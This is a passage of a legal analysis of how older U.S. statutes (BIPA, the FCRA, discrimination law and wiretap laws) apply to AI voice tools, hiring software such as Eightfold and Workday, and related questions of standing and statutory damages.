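She declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint, and lawyers have responded cautiously. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* warns employers that linking voice recordings to account information or employee records "may be enough". That cannot be right without a further condition, because an account name identifies the sender of a voice message whatever the sender sounds like, and any voicemail saved under a caller's name would be a voiceprint. Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio*, describes the dispute as whether Meta's voice-processing systems and account data could identify users "by their voices". This formulation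 is better because the account can supply the name, but the match must still come from a measurement of the voice.

Meta did better under California law when a federal judge dismissed a Messenger user's voiceprint suit in September 2026. The user had sued under an anti-hacking law (MediaPost, *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'*, 2026), and the judge found that he had authorized Meta to use his voice data (Kimery, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*, 2026). BIPA is more demanding because it requires written notice and consent.

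### Notetakers that tell speakers apart

Katelin Cruz, who had no Fireflies account, joined an online meeting of an Illinois organization on November 18, 2025, and someone there turned on the Fireflies notetaker. Her complaint, Werman and Frawley's *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI Corp* (2025), quotes the company's claim that its "Speaker Recognition" identifies different speakers "in meetings and audio files" and argues that this "necessarily" involves making a template of each participant's voice.

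That inference is weak for a live meeting, because the platform can identify whose microphone is active. It is much stronger for an uploaded file with everyone on one track, where the software has to distinguish the speakers by sound. Even then, the embeddings might last only until the transcript is finished. Cruz's claim would be strongest if Fireflies kept the embeddings and could use them to recognize the same person in another meeting. Her complaint cites a privacy policy with no fixed deletion date, but that policy covers personal information in general.

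Top Class Actions (2026) reported in March that Ethan Fricker had filed a similar suit in Illinois. No court had ruled on the merits of any case against Fireflies by August 12, 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg.

The biometric claim against Otter is further along, since Judge Lee let it proceed in her August 2026 ruling. MLex's *Otter.ai faces US biometric privacy lawsuit over Zoom voiceprint collection* (2025) describes the original complaint, which accused the company of capturing "speaker identification data" from people in Zoom meetings. Otter can still argue at summary judgment, as Meta did in *Zellmer*, that its data cannot identify anyone. To support that argument, it would need evidence about how long it keeps speaker embeddings and whether it compares them across meetings.

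By contrast, Amazon's Voice ID feature recognizes individual users of its Alexa assistant. Legal Newsline reported that a class could include nearly 1.2 million Illinois users for whom Amazon created a voiceprint. When a product is designed to recognize a person's voice, the plaintiff has much less to prove about how it works internally.

### Models trained on recorded voices

In May 2026 a group of Illinois journalists and audiobook narrators filed nine related class actions over the training of voice AI. Common Dreams lists the defendants as Adobe, Google and its parent Alphabet, Apple, Amazon, ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. Loevy & Loevy's *Marin v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the complaint against Meta, alleges that the company extracted voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of speech. These are allegedly "encoded in the parameters" of Meta's audio models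 and so can't be deleted like database entries. The plaintiffs want the court to order Meta to destroy the models or retrain them without the data.

The complaint cites Voicebox, which can imitate a voice from a two-second sample, as evidence of what the models can do. To imitate a voice this way, a model must capture something distinctive about the sample a user supplies. This doesn't show that it captured the same about each person whose recordings trained it, because a model can learn from many speakers how voices vary without keeping a separate description of each. The plaintiffs would have a stronger claim if Meta's engineers had computed an embedding for each speaker during training, or if the model could produce Carol Marin's voice on request without a sample.

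*When a voice becomes data* (Yelovets, October 20, 2026) noted that the allegations in the nine suits remained unproven. By early December, no ruling had been reported on whether BIPA covers voice cloning or training on recordings. The best-known cloning decision, *Lehrman v. Lovo*, came from a federal court in New York. ZwillGen reports that the court let voice actors pursue claims for breach of contract and under publicity and consumer-protection laws. Those claims fit cloning better than BIPA claims do, because they concern the use of a recognizable voice and do not depend on what a model stores.

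### Software that names nobody

The rule in *Zellmer* is hardest to apply to emotion recognition. A program may detect a smirk by measuring how the corners of the mouth move, which is literally a scan of face geometry. But many people smirk the same way, so the measurement may not identify anyone. In *Deyerler v. HireVue*, job applicants sued the interview company under BIPA for analyzing their faces. A federal judge in Chicago let the case proceed past a motion to dismiss in February 2024, four months before *Zellmer*.

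If Illinois courts follow the Ninth Circuit, the evidence in such a case should focus on the intermediate data the software computed. A record of one mouth movement is probably not an identifier. A full set of facial distances might be, and an embedding from a face recognition network almost certainly would be if the company kept it. The applicant's name on the video should not matter, just as an account name does not turn a voice message into a voiceprint. If Illinois courts instead treat every scan of face geometry as an identifier, the applicants do not need to prove any of this.

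Under the *Zellmer* reading, BIPA would not cover a label such as "nervous" on a named applicant's file, even though the label could keep her from getting a job. The legislature regulated data that identifies people, so opinions about them are a matter for other laws.

Some general-purpose AI models accept speech and could recognize a speaker, but their makers have instructed them not to. Norgle's footnote concerned a voiceprint that could identify a person. A model's general ability to compare voices is not a voiceprint of anybody, so that ability alone does not make the maker liable under the footnote. During an ordinary conversation, the model computes numbers that may reflect the user's voice. If the maker discards them when the conversation ends and has no named sample to compare them with, its position is close to Facebook's in *Zellmer*.

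A maker that stores the audio is in a more difficult position, because it could run a comparison at any time. But if that possibility were enough, every archive of recorded calls would count as a collection of voiceprints. A better rule would depend on what the system computed from the recording and whether the maker could identify the speaker from that.

Whether a model collects a biometric identifier can depend on what a user asks it to do. Suppose she uploads a clip of a colleague and asks whether the same man is speaking in an anonymous message. To answer, the model has to measure his voice well enough to distinguish it from others. He has not given written consent, and her acceptance of the maker's terms does not supply it. She may also be subject to BIPA herself, because its definition of a "private entity" includes "any individual".

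## When hiring software becomes a consumer reporting agency or an employer's agent

BIPA and the lie detector laws concern what a machine measures, or what someone uses it to find out. Job applicants have also sued hiring software companies under laws that regulate intermediaries. The FCRA covers companies that compile reports about people, and the discrimination laws cover both employers and their agents. In these suits, the plaintiffs compare the software vendor to a human intermediary, such as a background investigator or an outside recruiter.

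The FCRA and the discrimination laws do not specify how an investigator or a recruiter must work, so a vendor gains little by showing that its model reaches conclusions differently than they would. A company accused of running a polygraph, by contrast, can point out that its software does not measure pulse. A hiring vendor's best defense is that it only sold a tool, which the employer used to do the investigating or recruiting itself. Courts do not have to decide whether software can be a person, because the defendant is the company that supplies it.

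### The FCRA's two definitions

Senator William Proxmire, who sponsored the FCRA, told the Senate about a company with files on 45 million people. They included notes on drinking and "marital discords" that the company had gathered largely from neighbors. Sagafi, Aaronson, McNerney and colleagues' *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), which opened the main AI case under the act, quotes its two central definitions. A "consumer report" is:

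1. a written, oral or other communication of information
2. by a consumer reporting agency
3. that bears on a person's credit, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living
4. and that someone uses, or expects to use, as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, employment or another listed purpose.

A "consumer reporting agency" is a person or company that, for a fee or as a nonprofit cooperative:

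1. regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers
2. for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties.

The definitions of "consumer report" and "consumer reporting agency" are circular, because a report must come from an agency and an agency is a company that supplies reports. In practice, a court has to look at what the company does and why.

When a vendor charges employers to score job applicants, the score on a recruiter's screen is a communication. It probably also bears on personal characteristics, especially if the software labels people "team player" or "introvert", as the plaintiffs say Eightfold AI's does, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). A prediction that a particular person will do well in a job has to rest on something about that person, even if Eightfold describes its score as the match between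 a candidate and a job, not "a stand-alone score for a candidate".

Hiring software also easily meets the eligibility requirement, because the statute lists employment. An earlier suit over scores for retail customers failed on this requirement. Inside Class Actions' *Court Grants in Part Dismissal of Certain Privacy Claims* (2022) reports that the court found no consumer report because the scores had no bearing on anyone's eligibility for credit. The court gave no weight to the company's description of itself as a consumer reporting agency, and a vendor's description of itself as a software company is unlikely to count for more.

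A search service can fall outside the definition of a consumer reporting agency if it only points employers to other people. In 2015 a federal magistrate judge in California dismissed a suit over LinkedIn's reference searches, with permission to amend. The searches showed employers who might know a candidate, and Mintz (2015) explains that the extra step of contacting those people protected LinkedIn. An employer can act on a score directly, without that step.

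The remaining part of the definition is what the agency does. Grading an applicant is "evaluating" information about her in the ordinary sense, and because Congress wrote "assembling *or* evaluating", the vendor need not have assembled a file. The phrase "furnishing consumer reports to third parties" is harder to apply. The employer is a third party if the vendor made the report, but if the employer made the score itself with rented software, no one furnished it with a report.

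### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

On January 20, 2026, job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in a California state court under the FCRA and a similar state law, seeking to represent a class of applicants. Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal through a web address that included "eightfold.ai/careers", and she got no interview.

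Eightfold gives each applicant a Match Score from 0 to 5, in steps of half a point. The plaintiffs reconstruct the process from the company's engineering posts:

1. A language model compares the applicant's experience and skills with those in the job description.
2. Other software calculates features such as overlap of skills, progression of job titles, similarity to people who have done the job well, and the likelihood that the applicant would join such a company.
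3. A final model combines these features into a prediction. It has learned from tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs whose outcomes Eightfold knew.

The complaint often does not separate data about other people, which trained the models, from data about the applicant. The plaintiffs say the applicant's data includes her résumé, the employer's records, Eightfold's own store of past applications, and professional profiles from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub. They cite Eightfold's privacy policy for the professional profiles. They also allege that Eightfold collects social media profiles, location data and records of device activity. For Kistler herself, they plead this only "upon information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for facts they cannot yet support directly.

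Eightfold disputes this. Its spokesperson said that the company works with data that candidates share intentionally or customers provide, and that "We do not scrape social media and the like" (Kulp, 2026, *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool*). The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since a person with a public LinkedIn profile has arguably shared it intentionally, though not with every employer she applies to.

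The law firm Jones Walker stresses that the plaintiffs complain of secrecy, not bias. Before an agency supplies a report for hiring, the employer must certify that it has told the applicant about the report in a separate document and obtained her permission, and that it will show her the report before rejecting her because of it. Kistler says none of this happened. If Eightfold is an agency, it must also follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, and investigate when an applicant disputes one.

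Those duties suit facts better than predictions. An applicant can show that a report misstates her degree, but a score of 2 out of 5 is a forecast, and it is unclear what evidence would prove it inaccurate. But ZwillGen, which is generally cautious about the claim in *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), notes that courts have long applied the act to reports that contain opinions and information about reputation. A forecast is not excluded merely because an algorithm produced it.

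After moving the case to federal court, Eightfold asked for dismissal in April 2026. It argued that employers build the software into their own hiring systems and use it internally to analyze information that applicants provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In its July reply brief, Eightfold denied compiling dossiers from outside sources or selling reports. It called the FCRA "a lasting solution — just to a different problem", according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). On October 1, Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) still described the theory as untested, and no report of a ruling had appeared by early December.

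Jon Polenberg, a lawyer who represents businesses, supports Eightfold's view in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026). He argues that a model only responds when somebody activates it, for instance by submitting a résumé, so its developer neither chooses the person nor starts the evaluation. By that reasoning, a credit bureau wouldn't be a consumer reporting agency either, because it sends out a report when a lender asks for one and doesn't choose who applies for the loan.

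Polenberg's questions about control are more useful. He asks who gathered and analyzed the information, who delivered the report, and who controlled the data and the use of the results. An employer decides when to use Eightfold's software and what to do with the score. But if the plaintiffs are right, Eightfold supplied some of the data about the applicant and nearly all of the method, unlike a company that rents out an empty database.

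Eightfold's opponents also have better evidence of what legislators had in mind than most plaintiffs in these cases. The congressional record from 1970 contains a warning about people reduced to "impersonal 'blips'" in "a stolid and unthinking machine" that could make them unemployable. The legislators who passed CIPA in 1967 left no comparable remark about software that answers the telephone. The 1970 warning doesn't settle who counts as an agency, but it makes it hard to argue that computerized judgments of job applicants fall outside what Congress was concerned about when it passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

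### The circular that the consumer bureau withdrew

The plaintiffs also rely on an official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the agencies that enforce the FCRA. In an October 2024 circular on "algorithmic scores" in hiring, the Bureau reasoned that a company could be assembling or evaluating consumer information if it collected such data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers, or if it made its scores with data from anywhere other than the employer receiving them, such as other employers or public sources.

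The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, about eight months before Kistler sued. The withdrawal did not change the act's wording, and the circular had never bound the courts. Judges also have less reason to follow agencies since the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must interpret unclear statutes themselves. The plaintiffs can still use the circular's reasoning, but they cannot present it as the government's current view.

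### A score built only from a résumé

A vendor that considers only an applicant's uploaded résumé and the employer's job description still seems to fit the literal definition of a consumer reporting agency. It evaluates information on a consumer for a fee and sends the result to an employer that will use it in hiring. The definition does not require the information to come from someone other than the consumer.

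Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* raises a possible defense for the vendor, the exclusion for reports that cover only the maker's own "transactions or experiences" with the consumer. The exclusion plainly protects a former boss who describes her own experience of an employee. The magistrate judge in the LinkedIn case also applied it to work histories that members had given to LinkedIn. But those members had chosen to deal with LinkedIn, whereas a PayPal applicant gives her résumé to PayPal and may never have heard of Eightfold. A vendor that interviews or tests applicants itself has a better claim to the exclusion.

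Another argument for vendors, from ZwillGen, is that applicants control what the algorithm screens because they supply the data. But applicants don't control how the software interprets that data. A program might misread a two-column résumé and drop the last ten years of an applicant's career. The applicant would then lose the job because of a mistake in a report she never saw, which is the harm Congress set out to prevent.

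The withdrawn circular would cover many résumé-only scores, because almost every vendor trains its models on outside data. That seems too broad. The training data describe other people, and an applicant's score gives the employer no information about those people. If training on outside data were enough to make a vendor a consumer reporting agency, a company that graded typing tests with a model could become one.

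A résumé-only claim is therefore possible under the statute's text but clearly weaker than Kistler's. A judge who worried that "evaluating" was too broad would probably require some outside information about the applicant herself. Vendors could then avoid the statute by dropping the outside data and still score applicants in secret. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University, told Kulp that even a successful suit would bring only limited transparency, probably not enough to ensure these systems are fair.

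### Mobley v. Workday

Applicants who object to the outcome of screening rather than its secrecy can turn to discrimination laws. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One job allegedly required the same qualifications as work he was already doing for the company on contract. For another, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

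Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers, so he had to show that discrimination laws covered a software vendor. Those laws apply to an "employer", defined to include "any agent" of one, and to an "employment agency". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported him, arguing that Workday's screening and referrals made it an employment agency, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*.

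On July 12, 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she noted that an employment agency by definition "procures" workers, meaning that it finds candidates for an employer. Mobley had found the jobs himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and had not plausibly alleged that Workday looked for candidates rather than screening those who applied.

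In *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent. Federal appeals courts outside the Ninth Circuit had held that a third party can itself be liable when an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools performed such a function by rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview. Workday had advertised that its software could speed up hiring by "automatically dispositioning" candidates, and the rejections in the middle of the night suggested that no person was involved.

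Workday replied that it only sold software. Judge Lin answered that the statutes do not distinguish between delegating decisions to a human and delegating them to an automated system. She wrote that courts had always looked at the function the employer delegated, not at how the delegate carried it out. Her example was a 1982 appeals court decision about a retirement benefits administrator that used mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. The court held the administrator liable without asking how it did the calculations. On Workday's theory, Lin wrote, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that paid women less. She wrote that treating software and human decision-makers differently would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

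The judge also tested the theory with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly designs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the design to be liable for intentional discrimination. So unless the vendor could be liable as an agent, it seemed that nobody would be liable.

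Treating Workday as an employer's agent is the strongest form of functional equivalence argument because it does not stretch any word to fit a machine. The company is the agent, and the software is how it does the work. Workday argued that the problem needed new legislation, but Judge Lin replied that Congress had already dealt with it by writing "any agent". Holmes could not have given the same answer about airplanes in *McBoyle*, where the statute named vehicles.

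The reasoning is more vulnerable on what makes someone an agent. In ordinary law, an agent acts under the control of the person it represents. Lin had to distinguish a Ninth Circuit decision that individual supervisors are not personally liable, and she did so partly on the ground that nobody alleged Workday was under its customers' tight control. Workday could use that on appeal to argue that it isn't an agent. The best reply is that agency requires a right of control, not constant supervision, and employers can switch off Workday's AI features or ignore the results. Workday's broadest objection was that agents can never be separately liable. It first raised this at the hearing, and Lin held that this was too late but rejected the argument anyway.

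She did not extend this to software that merely applies criteria set by the employer. The vendor is then like a company whose spreadsheet an employer uses to sort applicants by age, because the employer has discriminated without delegating anything to the vendor. A filter that rejects everyone without a nursing license involves no delegation, but a model that selects promising nurses by criteria the employer didn't set does.

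In the call cases, ConverseNow hoped to avoid liability for eavesdropping by being treated as part of Domino's. In *Mobley*, by contrast, acting in the employer's place is the basis for holding a vendor liable. A company that sells automated interviews could face both kinds of claim. Arguing that its software is simply the employer's own way of interviewing people might win the wiretap case but weaken its defense in the discrimination case.

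### The collective and the rulings of 2026

On May 16, 2025, Judge Lin let Mobley notify other applicants that they could join his age discrimination claim. He alleges disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since September 24, 2020 and whom its AI did not recommend. The software must also have scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and either sent the employer the result or rejected the application automatically.

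Workday objected that it does not recommend anyone, but it had described a feature, Candidate Skills Match, that compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Judge Lin found this enough for now in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), and left the parties to negotiate whether "fair" counts as a refusal to recommend. Workday also said that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period. Lin replied that alleged widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

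The order is weak evidence that the software discriminates. At this stage the plaintiffs needed little more than plausible allegations that everyone faced the same system, and Lin declined to weigh Workday's evidence against them. After the parties finish exchanging documents, Workday can ask her to break up the collective, and she will apply a stricter standard. Applicants had until March 7, 2026 to join, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*.

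The main dispute of 2026 has been whether the Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets job applicants bring disparate impact claims, a question unrelated to AI. Workday argued in January that it does not. HR Dive reports that the full Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have agreed with that reading, and that Workday relied on *Loper Bright* to challenge a 2017 decision from Lin's court that went the other way. The provision at issue protects a person's "status as an employee", which an applicant does not yet have, but it also forbids practices that deprive "any individual" of job opportunities, which supports Mobley.

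In March, Lin let the disparate impact claims continue and gave the plaintiffs permission to amend their disability claims and some California-law claims, according to Mealey's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026). In July she refused to let Workday take the age question to the Ninth Circuit early. If the Ninth Circuit eventually sides with the other two courts, the whole collective could lose, no matter how the software works. Mobley's race claim would survive because Title VII expressly mentions applicants.

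The plaintiffs have also had setbacks. In January the judge said evidence suggested their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. On June 1 a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs will have to show a disparity with their own statistics, drawn from records that list graduation years more often than ages.

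Three weeks later Lin allowed claims under California's civil rights law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the plaintiffs had linked the claims to the state by alleging that Workday designs and runs its screening tools there. If courts accept this link, a vendor based in California could be liable under California law for rejections in other states.

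Federal enforcement has moved away from disparate impact claims. In 2024 a federal agency supported Mobley in court, but Mills reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued that enforcing disparate impact rules contradicts Title VII. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a memo cannot remove it, so private suits like Mobley's now matter more.

### Suing the employer instead

In *Harper v. Sirius XM Radio*, filed in a federal court in Michigan in August 2025, a rejected applicant sued the employer. According to ZwillGen, Harper alleges that Sirius XM relied on an AI tool that screened applicants by details such as zip code and educational history, which can act as proxies for race. The allegations were still unproven when ZwillGen updated its survey in June 2026.

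ZwillGen describes the suit as an extension of Mobley's theory to employers, but Harper needs much less of that theory. Sirius XM is an employer, so the law explicitly covers it, and an employer cannot avoid its duties by delegating them. A disparate impact claim does not depend on whether the employer knew how the tool worked. Harper's difficulty is identifying a practice and proving that it caused a racial disparity. An employer has the records of whom it rejected, but the vendor may be the only company that knows why. Mobley can seek evidence across many employers, but he has to prove that Workday took part in the decisions.

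### When a score is itself a decision

The European Union's highest court ruled on a similar division of responsibility on December 7, 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained the method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision.

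Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them. There are exceptions, such as when a law authorizes the decision or the person explicitly consents. The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led the lender to refuse the loan.

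The judges' main reason resembles Lin's. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked. Both courts refused to let a duty disappear because one company judges a person and another acts on the judgment. The European court read "decision" broadly rather than treating SCHUFA as the lender's agent, so it did not have to consider whether the lender controlled SCHUFA.

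The two rulings differ on how much the customer must rely on the software. Lin defined her collective to include people whose low rating reached an employer, whatever weight the employer gave it. Under the FCRA, too, a report need only be one factor. The SCHUFA judgment requires heavy reliance, so Article 22 probably would not cover a score if a recruiter read every application and often overruled the ranking. But under it the source of the data does not matter. A European applicant whom employers routinely rejected based on a score drawn only from her own résumé could invoke the judgment against the vendor, while an American in her position would still have to argue that the vendor is a consumer reporting agency.

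## Harm, damages and settlement

A plaintiff can persuade a federal court that an older statute covers an AI system and still have her claim dismissed if the violation did not harm her. A company with a good defense may settle anyway, because the damages could ruin it if the defense failed.

### What counts as harm

Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes. A plaintiff has standing only if she has suffered an injury, the defendant caused it, and a ruling could remedy it. The injury must also be "concrete", which is easy to show for lost wages and much harder for lost privacy.

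The Supreme Court set the rule for when an intangible injury gives someone standing to sue in two FCRA cases. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a website had published an inaccurate profile of a man, and the Court held that breaking a statute does not automatically injure the person it protects. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court asked whether their injury closely resembled a harm that American courts have traditionally recognized, and compared it to defamation, which requires sharing the statement with a third party. Only the 1,853 people whose reports the bureau had sent to businesses had standing.

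A plaintiff suing over AI must therefore compare the software with an older device to satisfy the statute, and her injury with an older wrong to satisfy Article III.

In *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of Ashley Popa's suit on August 26, 2025, because she had not shown a sufficient injury. Popa had browsed for pet supplies on a website that used Clarity, Microsoft's session replay software, and sued under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. Clarity recorded her clicks and mouse movements, but a screenshot in her complaint indicated that it hid her street number and zip code. Judge Jed Rakoff considered two older privacy wrongs, intrusion upon seclusion (prying into someone's private affairs in a highly offensive way) and public disclosure of private facts, but thought Clarity was more like a store clerk watching which aisles shoppers visit.

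Popa argued that violating any law that protects privacy is injury enough. Rakoff answered that the common law recognized only particular privacy wrongs, never a general right to privacy, and that Popa had to show an injury like one of those wrongs. He left room for cases about sensitive medical or financial information. The comparison to a store clerk fits how little Microsoft learned, but a clerk is employed by the store. The extension and capability tests are supposed to decide whether a software vendor is in the same position.

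Judges have since applied *Popa* to more sensitive facts. In *Timothee v. Meta* (April 2026), people who had used food bank websites complained that tracking pixels sent Meta their addresses and their intention to seek food assistance. Inside Class Actions reports that a federal judge in California found they had no standing to sue the food banks, because they had cited no authority treating such a disclosure as highly offensive. That seems harsh, since most people would mind a stranger knowing they needed free food much more than knowing their taste in pet products. The judge allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint.

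Plaintiffs whose conversations were captured by an AI tool have done better on standing. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, Judge Jenkins of the Northern District of Illinois found that the alleged harm did not resemble public disclosure, because RingCentral allegedly used the calls only internally, including to improve its products. But she called wiretapping a "quintessential example" of intrusion upon seclusion. Seventh Circuit precedent compares the kind of harm, not its degree, so Lisota had standing even though she had only asked about dental appointments. Her claim still failed because the provider exception applied. Jenkins dismissed her amended complaint with prejudice on July 24, 2026, according to the Becker's article *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*.

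Judge Lee found standing in the *Otter* case even though she has to follow *Popa*. Otter had argued that the plaintiffs suffered no concrete injury, according to Baird Holm. She held that recording, transcribing and keeping private conversations without consent was plausibly a concrete injury, MLex reported. The rulings are compatible because secretly listening to a conversation is a long-recognized wrong, unlike watching someone shop.

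Aiello, in *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, argues that *Popa* could make the capability test unenforceable in federal court, because the ability to cause harm is not harm. That objection applies to the Gemini plaintiffs. It applies less well to a vendor that counts as an outsider to a call, because the vendor has already heard the call by the time anyone sues.

### One statute, two results

Brendan Baker and Mozart Saint Cyr both took HireVue interviews and sued over the missing lie detector notice, but only Baker had standing. CVS had not challenged Baker's claim that the interview was a lie detector test. JPMorgan did challenge Saint Cyr's claim, and Judge Murphy found his allegations "wholly conclusory", as Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly reported. Without a lie detector test, the judge saw no injury from the missing notice.

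Courts are supposed to decide standing before the merits, but here standing depended on the merits. It also depended on which arguments the employer chose to make, so the two results are only weak evidence that the judges disagreed about what counts as harm.

### The question in *Drummer*

The Ninth Circuit may soon have to decide whether *Popa* defeats pen register claims. In *Drummer v. CoStar Group*, visitors to CoStar's websites allege that tracking software collected and shared their IP addresses. Judge Jesus Bernal of the Central District of California found this a concrete injury. According to ZwillGen, the court certified the standing question for immediate appeal in February 2026. Most district judges have found standing in such cases, mainly because companies use the data to build profiles of people, but some have not.

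The *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief* (2026) objects that Bernal never matched the injury to a specific older wrong, as *Popa* requires. If its account of his order is accurate, that is a good reason to send the case back. The plaintiffs wouldn't necessarily lose, because a profile that follows someone from site to site is more intrusive than a record of one visit to a pet shop's website. The appeal was still pending in late August 2026. California's pen register reform, which reaches some pending suits, may end the case before the appeal is decided.

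### Why a federal dismissal may not end the case

Article III's standing requirement does not bind state courts. If a company moves a suit from state to federal court and the federal judge finds that the plaintiff lacks standing, the judge sends it back. Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal* explains that this happened to Saint Cyr's notice claim. A plaintiff who started in federal court can usually refile in state court if the deadline has not passed.

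A company that wins on standing can therefore lose its preferred court and still face the suit. Kistler filed her FCRA suit against Eightfold in a California state court, and Eightfold moved it to federal court. If a federal judge decided that secret scoring had not concretely harmed her, the case would probably return to state court, where a judge would still have to decide whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency.

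In state court, the limits on who can sue come from the statutes. The Massachusetts law allows suits by a person "aggrieved" by a violation, and the judge in *Ababio* dismissed the notice claims because the employers had used no lie detectors. In California, Reuters is arguing that the man suing it under the pen register ban has no privacy interest in his IP address and therefore no right to sue under the statute.

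### What a violation costs

The older statutes set very different sums:

| Law | Fixed sum | What else a plaintiff can recover |
|---|---|---|
| CIPA | $5,000 per violation | Three times actual losses, if that is more |
| Massachusetts lie detector law | At least $500 | Triple lost wages, lawyers' fees |
| BIPA | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if reckless or intentional | Lawyers' fees, an injunction |
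| FCRA | $100 to $1,000 per person, for willful violations only | Punitive damages, lawyers' fees |

Law firms disagree about how to count minimum damages under the Massachusetts lie detector statute. Jones Day's *Increase in Class Actions Alleging Violations of Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute* gives the minimum as $500 per claimant, while Barclay Damon's *Massachusetts Employers Required to Provide Job Applicants Notice* gives it as $500 per violation. The difference would matter to someone who applied to the same employer ten times. Under the FCRA, a person harmed by negligence can recover only proven losses and lawyers' fees.

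Suppose an AI phone vendor answers 100,000 calls for California restaurants, from 40,000 different people, without valid consent. If each call is one violation of CIPA, the vendor owes $500 million, at $5,000 per violation. If a court allows only one $5,000 award per caller, the vendor owes $200 million. ConverseNow, which advertises millions of calls a month nationwide, would handle 100,000 in a day or two.

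If the vendor's lawyers think the plaintiffs have only a 2 percent chance of winning the larger sum, the expected loss is still $10 million, before the cost of exchanging documents, hiring experts and going to trial. Paying $5 million to settle is therefore sensible even for a vendor that is 98 percent sure it did nothing unlawful. A small company might pay more than the expected loss because it could not survive losing. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that very large total statutory damages can violate constitutional due process, but this does little to help a defendant until it has lost.

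### BIPA damages before and after 2024

How courts count violations has mattered most under BIPA. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), a manager had to scan her fingerprint to see her pay stubs. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a company violates the act every time it scans someone without the required consent, not only the first time. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers. The court said judges seemed to have discretion over damages and suggested that the legislature look at the problem.

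A worker who scans a finger at the start and end of each shift makes about 500 scans in a 250-day year. At $1,000 per scan, that worker's claim came to $500,000 a year before the legislature amended the act in August 2024. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* explains that repeatedly collecting the same identifier from the same person by the same method now counts as one violation with one recovery. The worker's claim falls to $1,000, or $5,000 if the employer acted recklessly or intentionally. A person whose voice a notetaker measures in fifty meetings would likewise have one claim. A company that takes both a voiceprint and a face scan could still owe for each.

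The amendment did not specify whether it applied to pending suits, and several trial judges decided that it did not. The Seventh Circuit overturned three of those decisions in *Clay v. Union Pacific* on April 1, 2026. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026), the court reasoned that the amendment changed only the damages available, not the rules of conduct.

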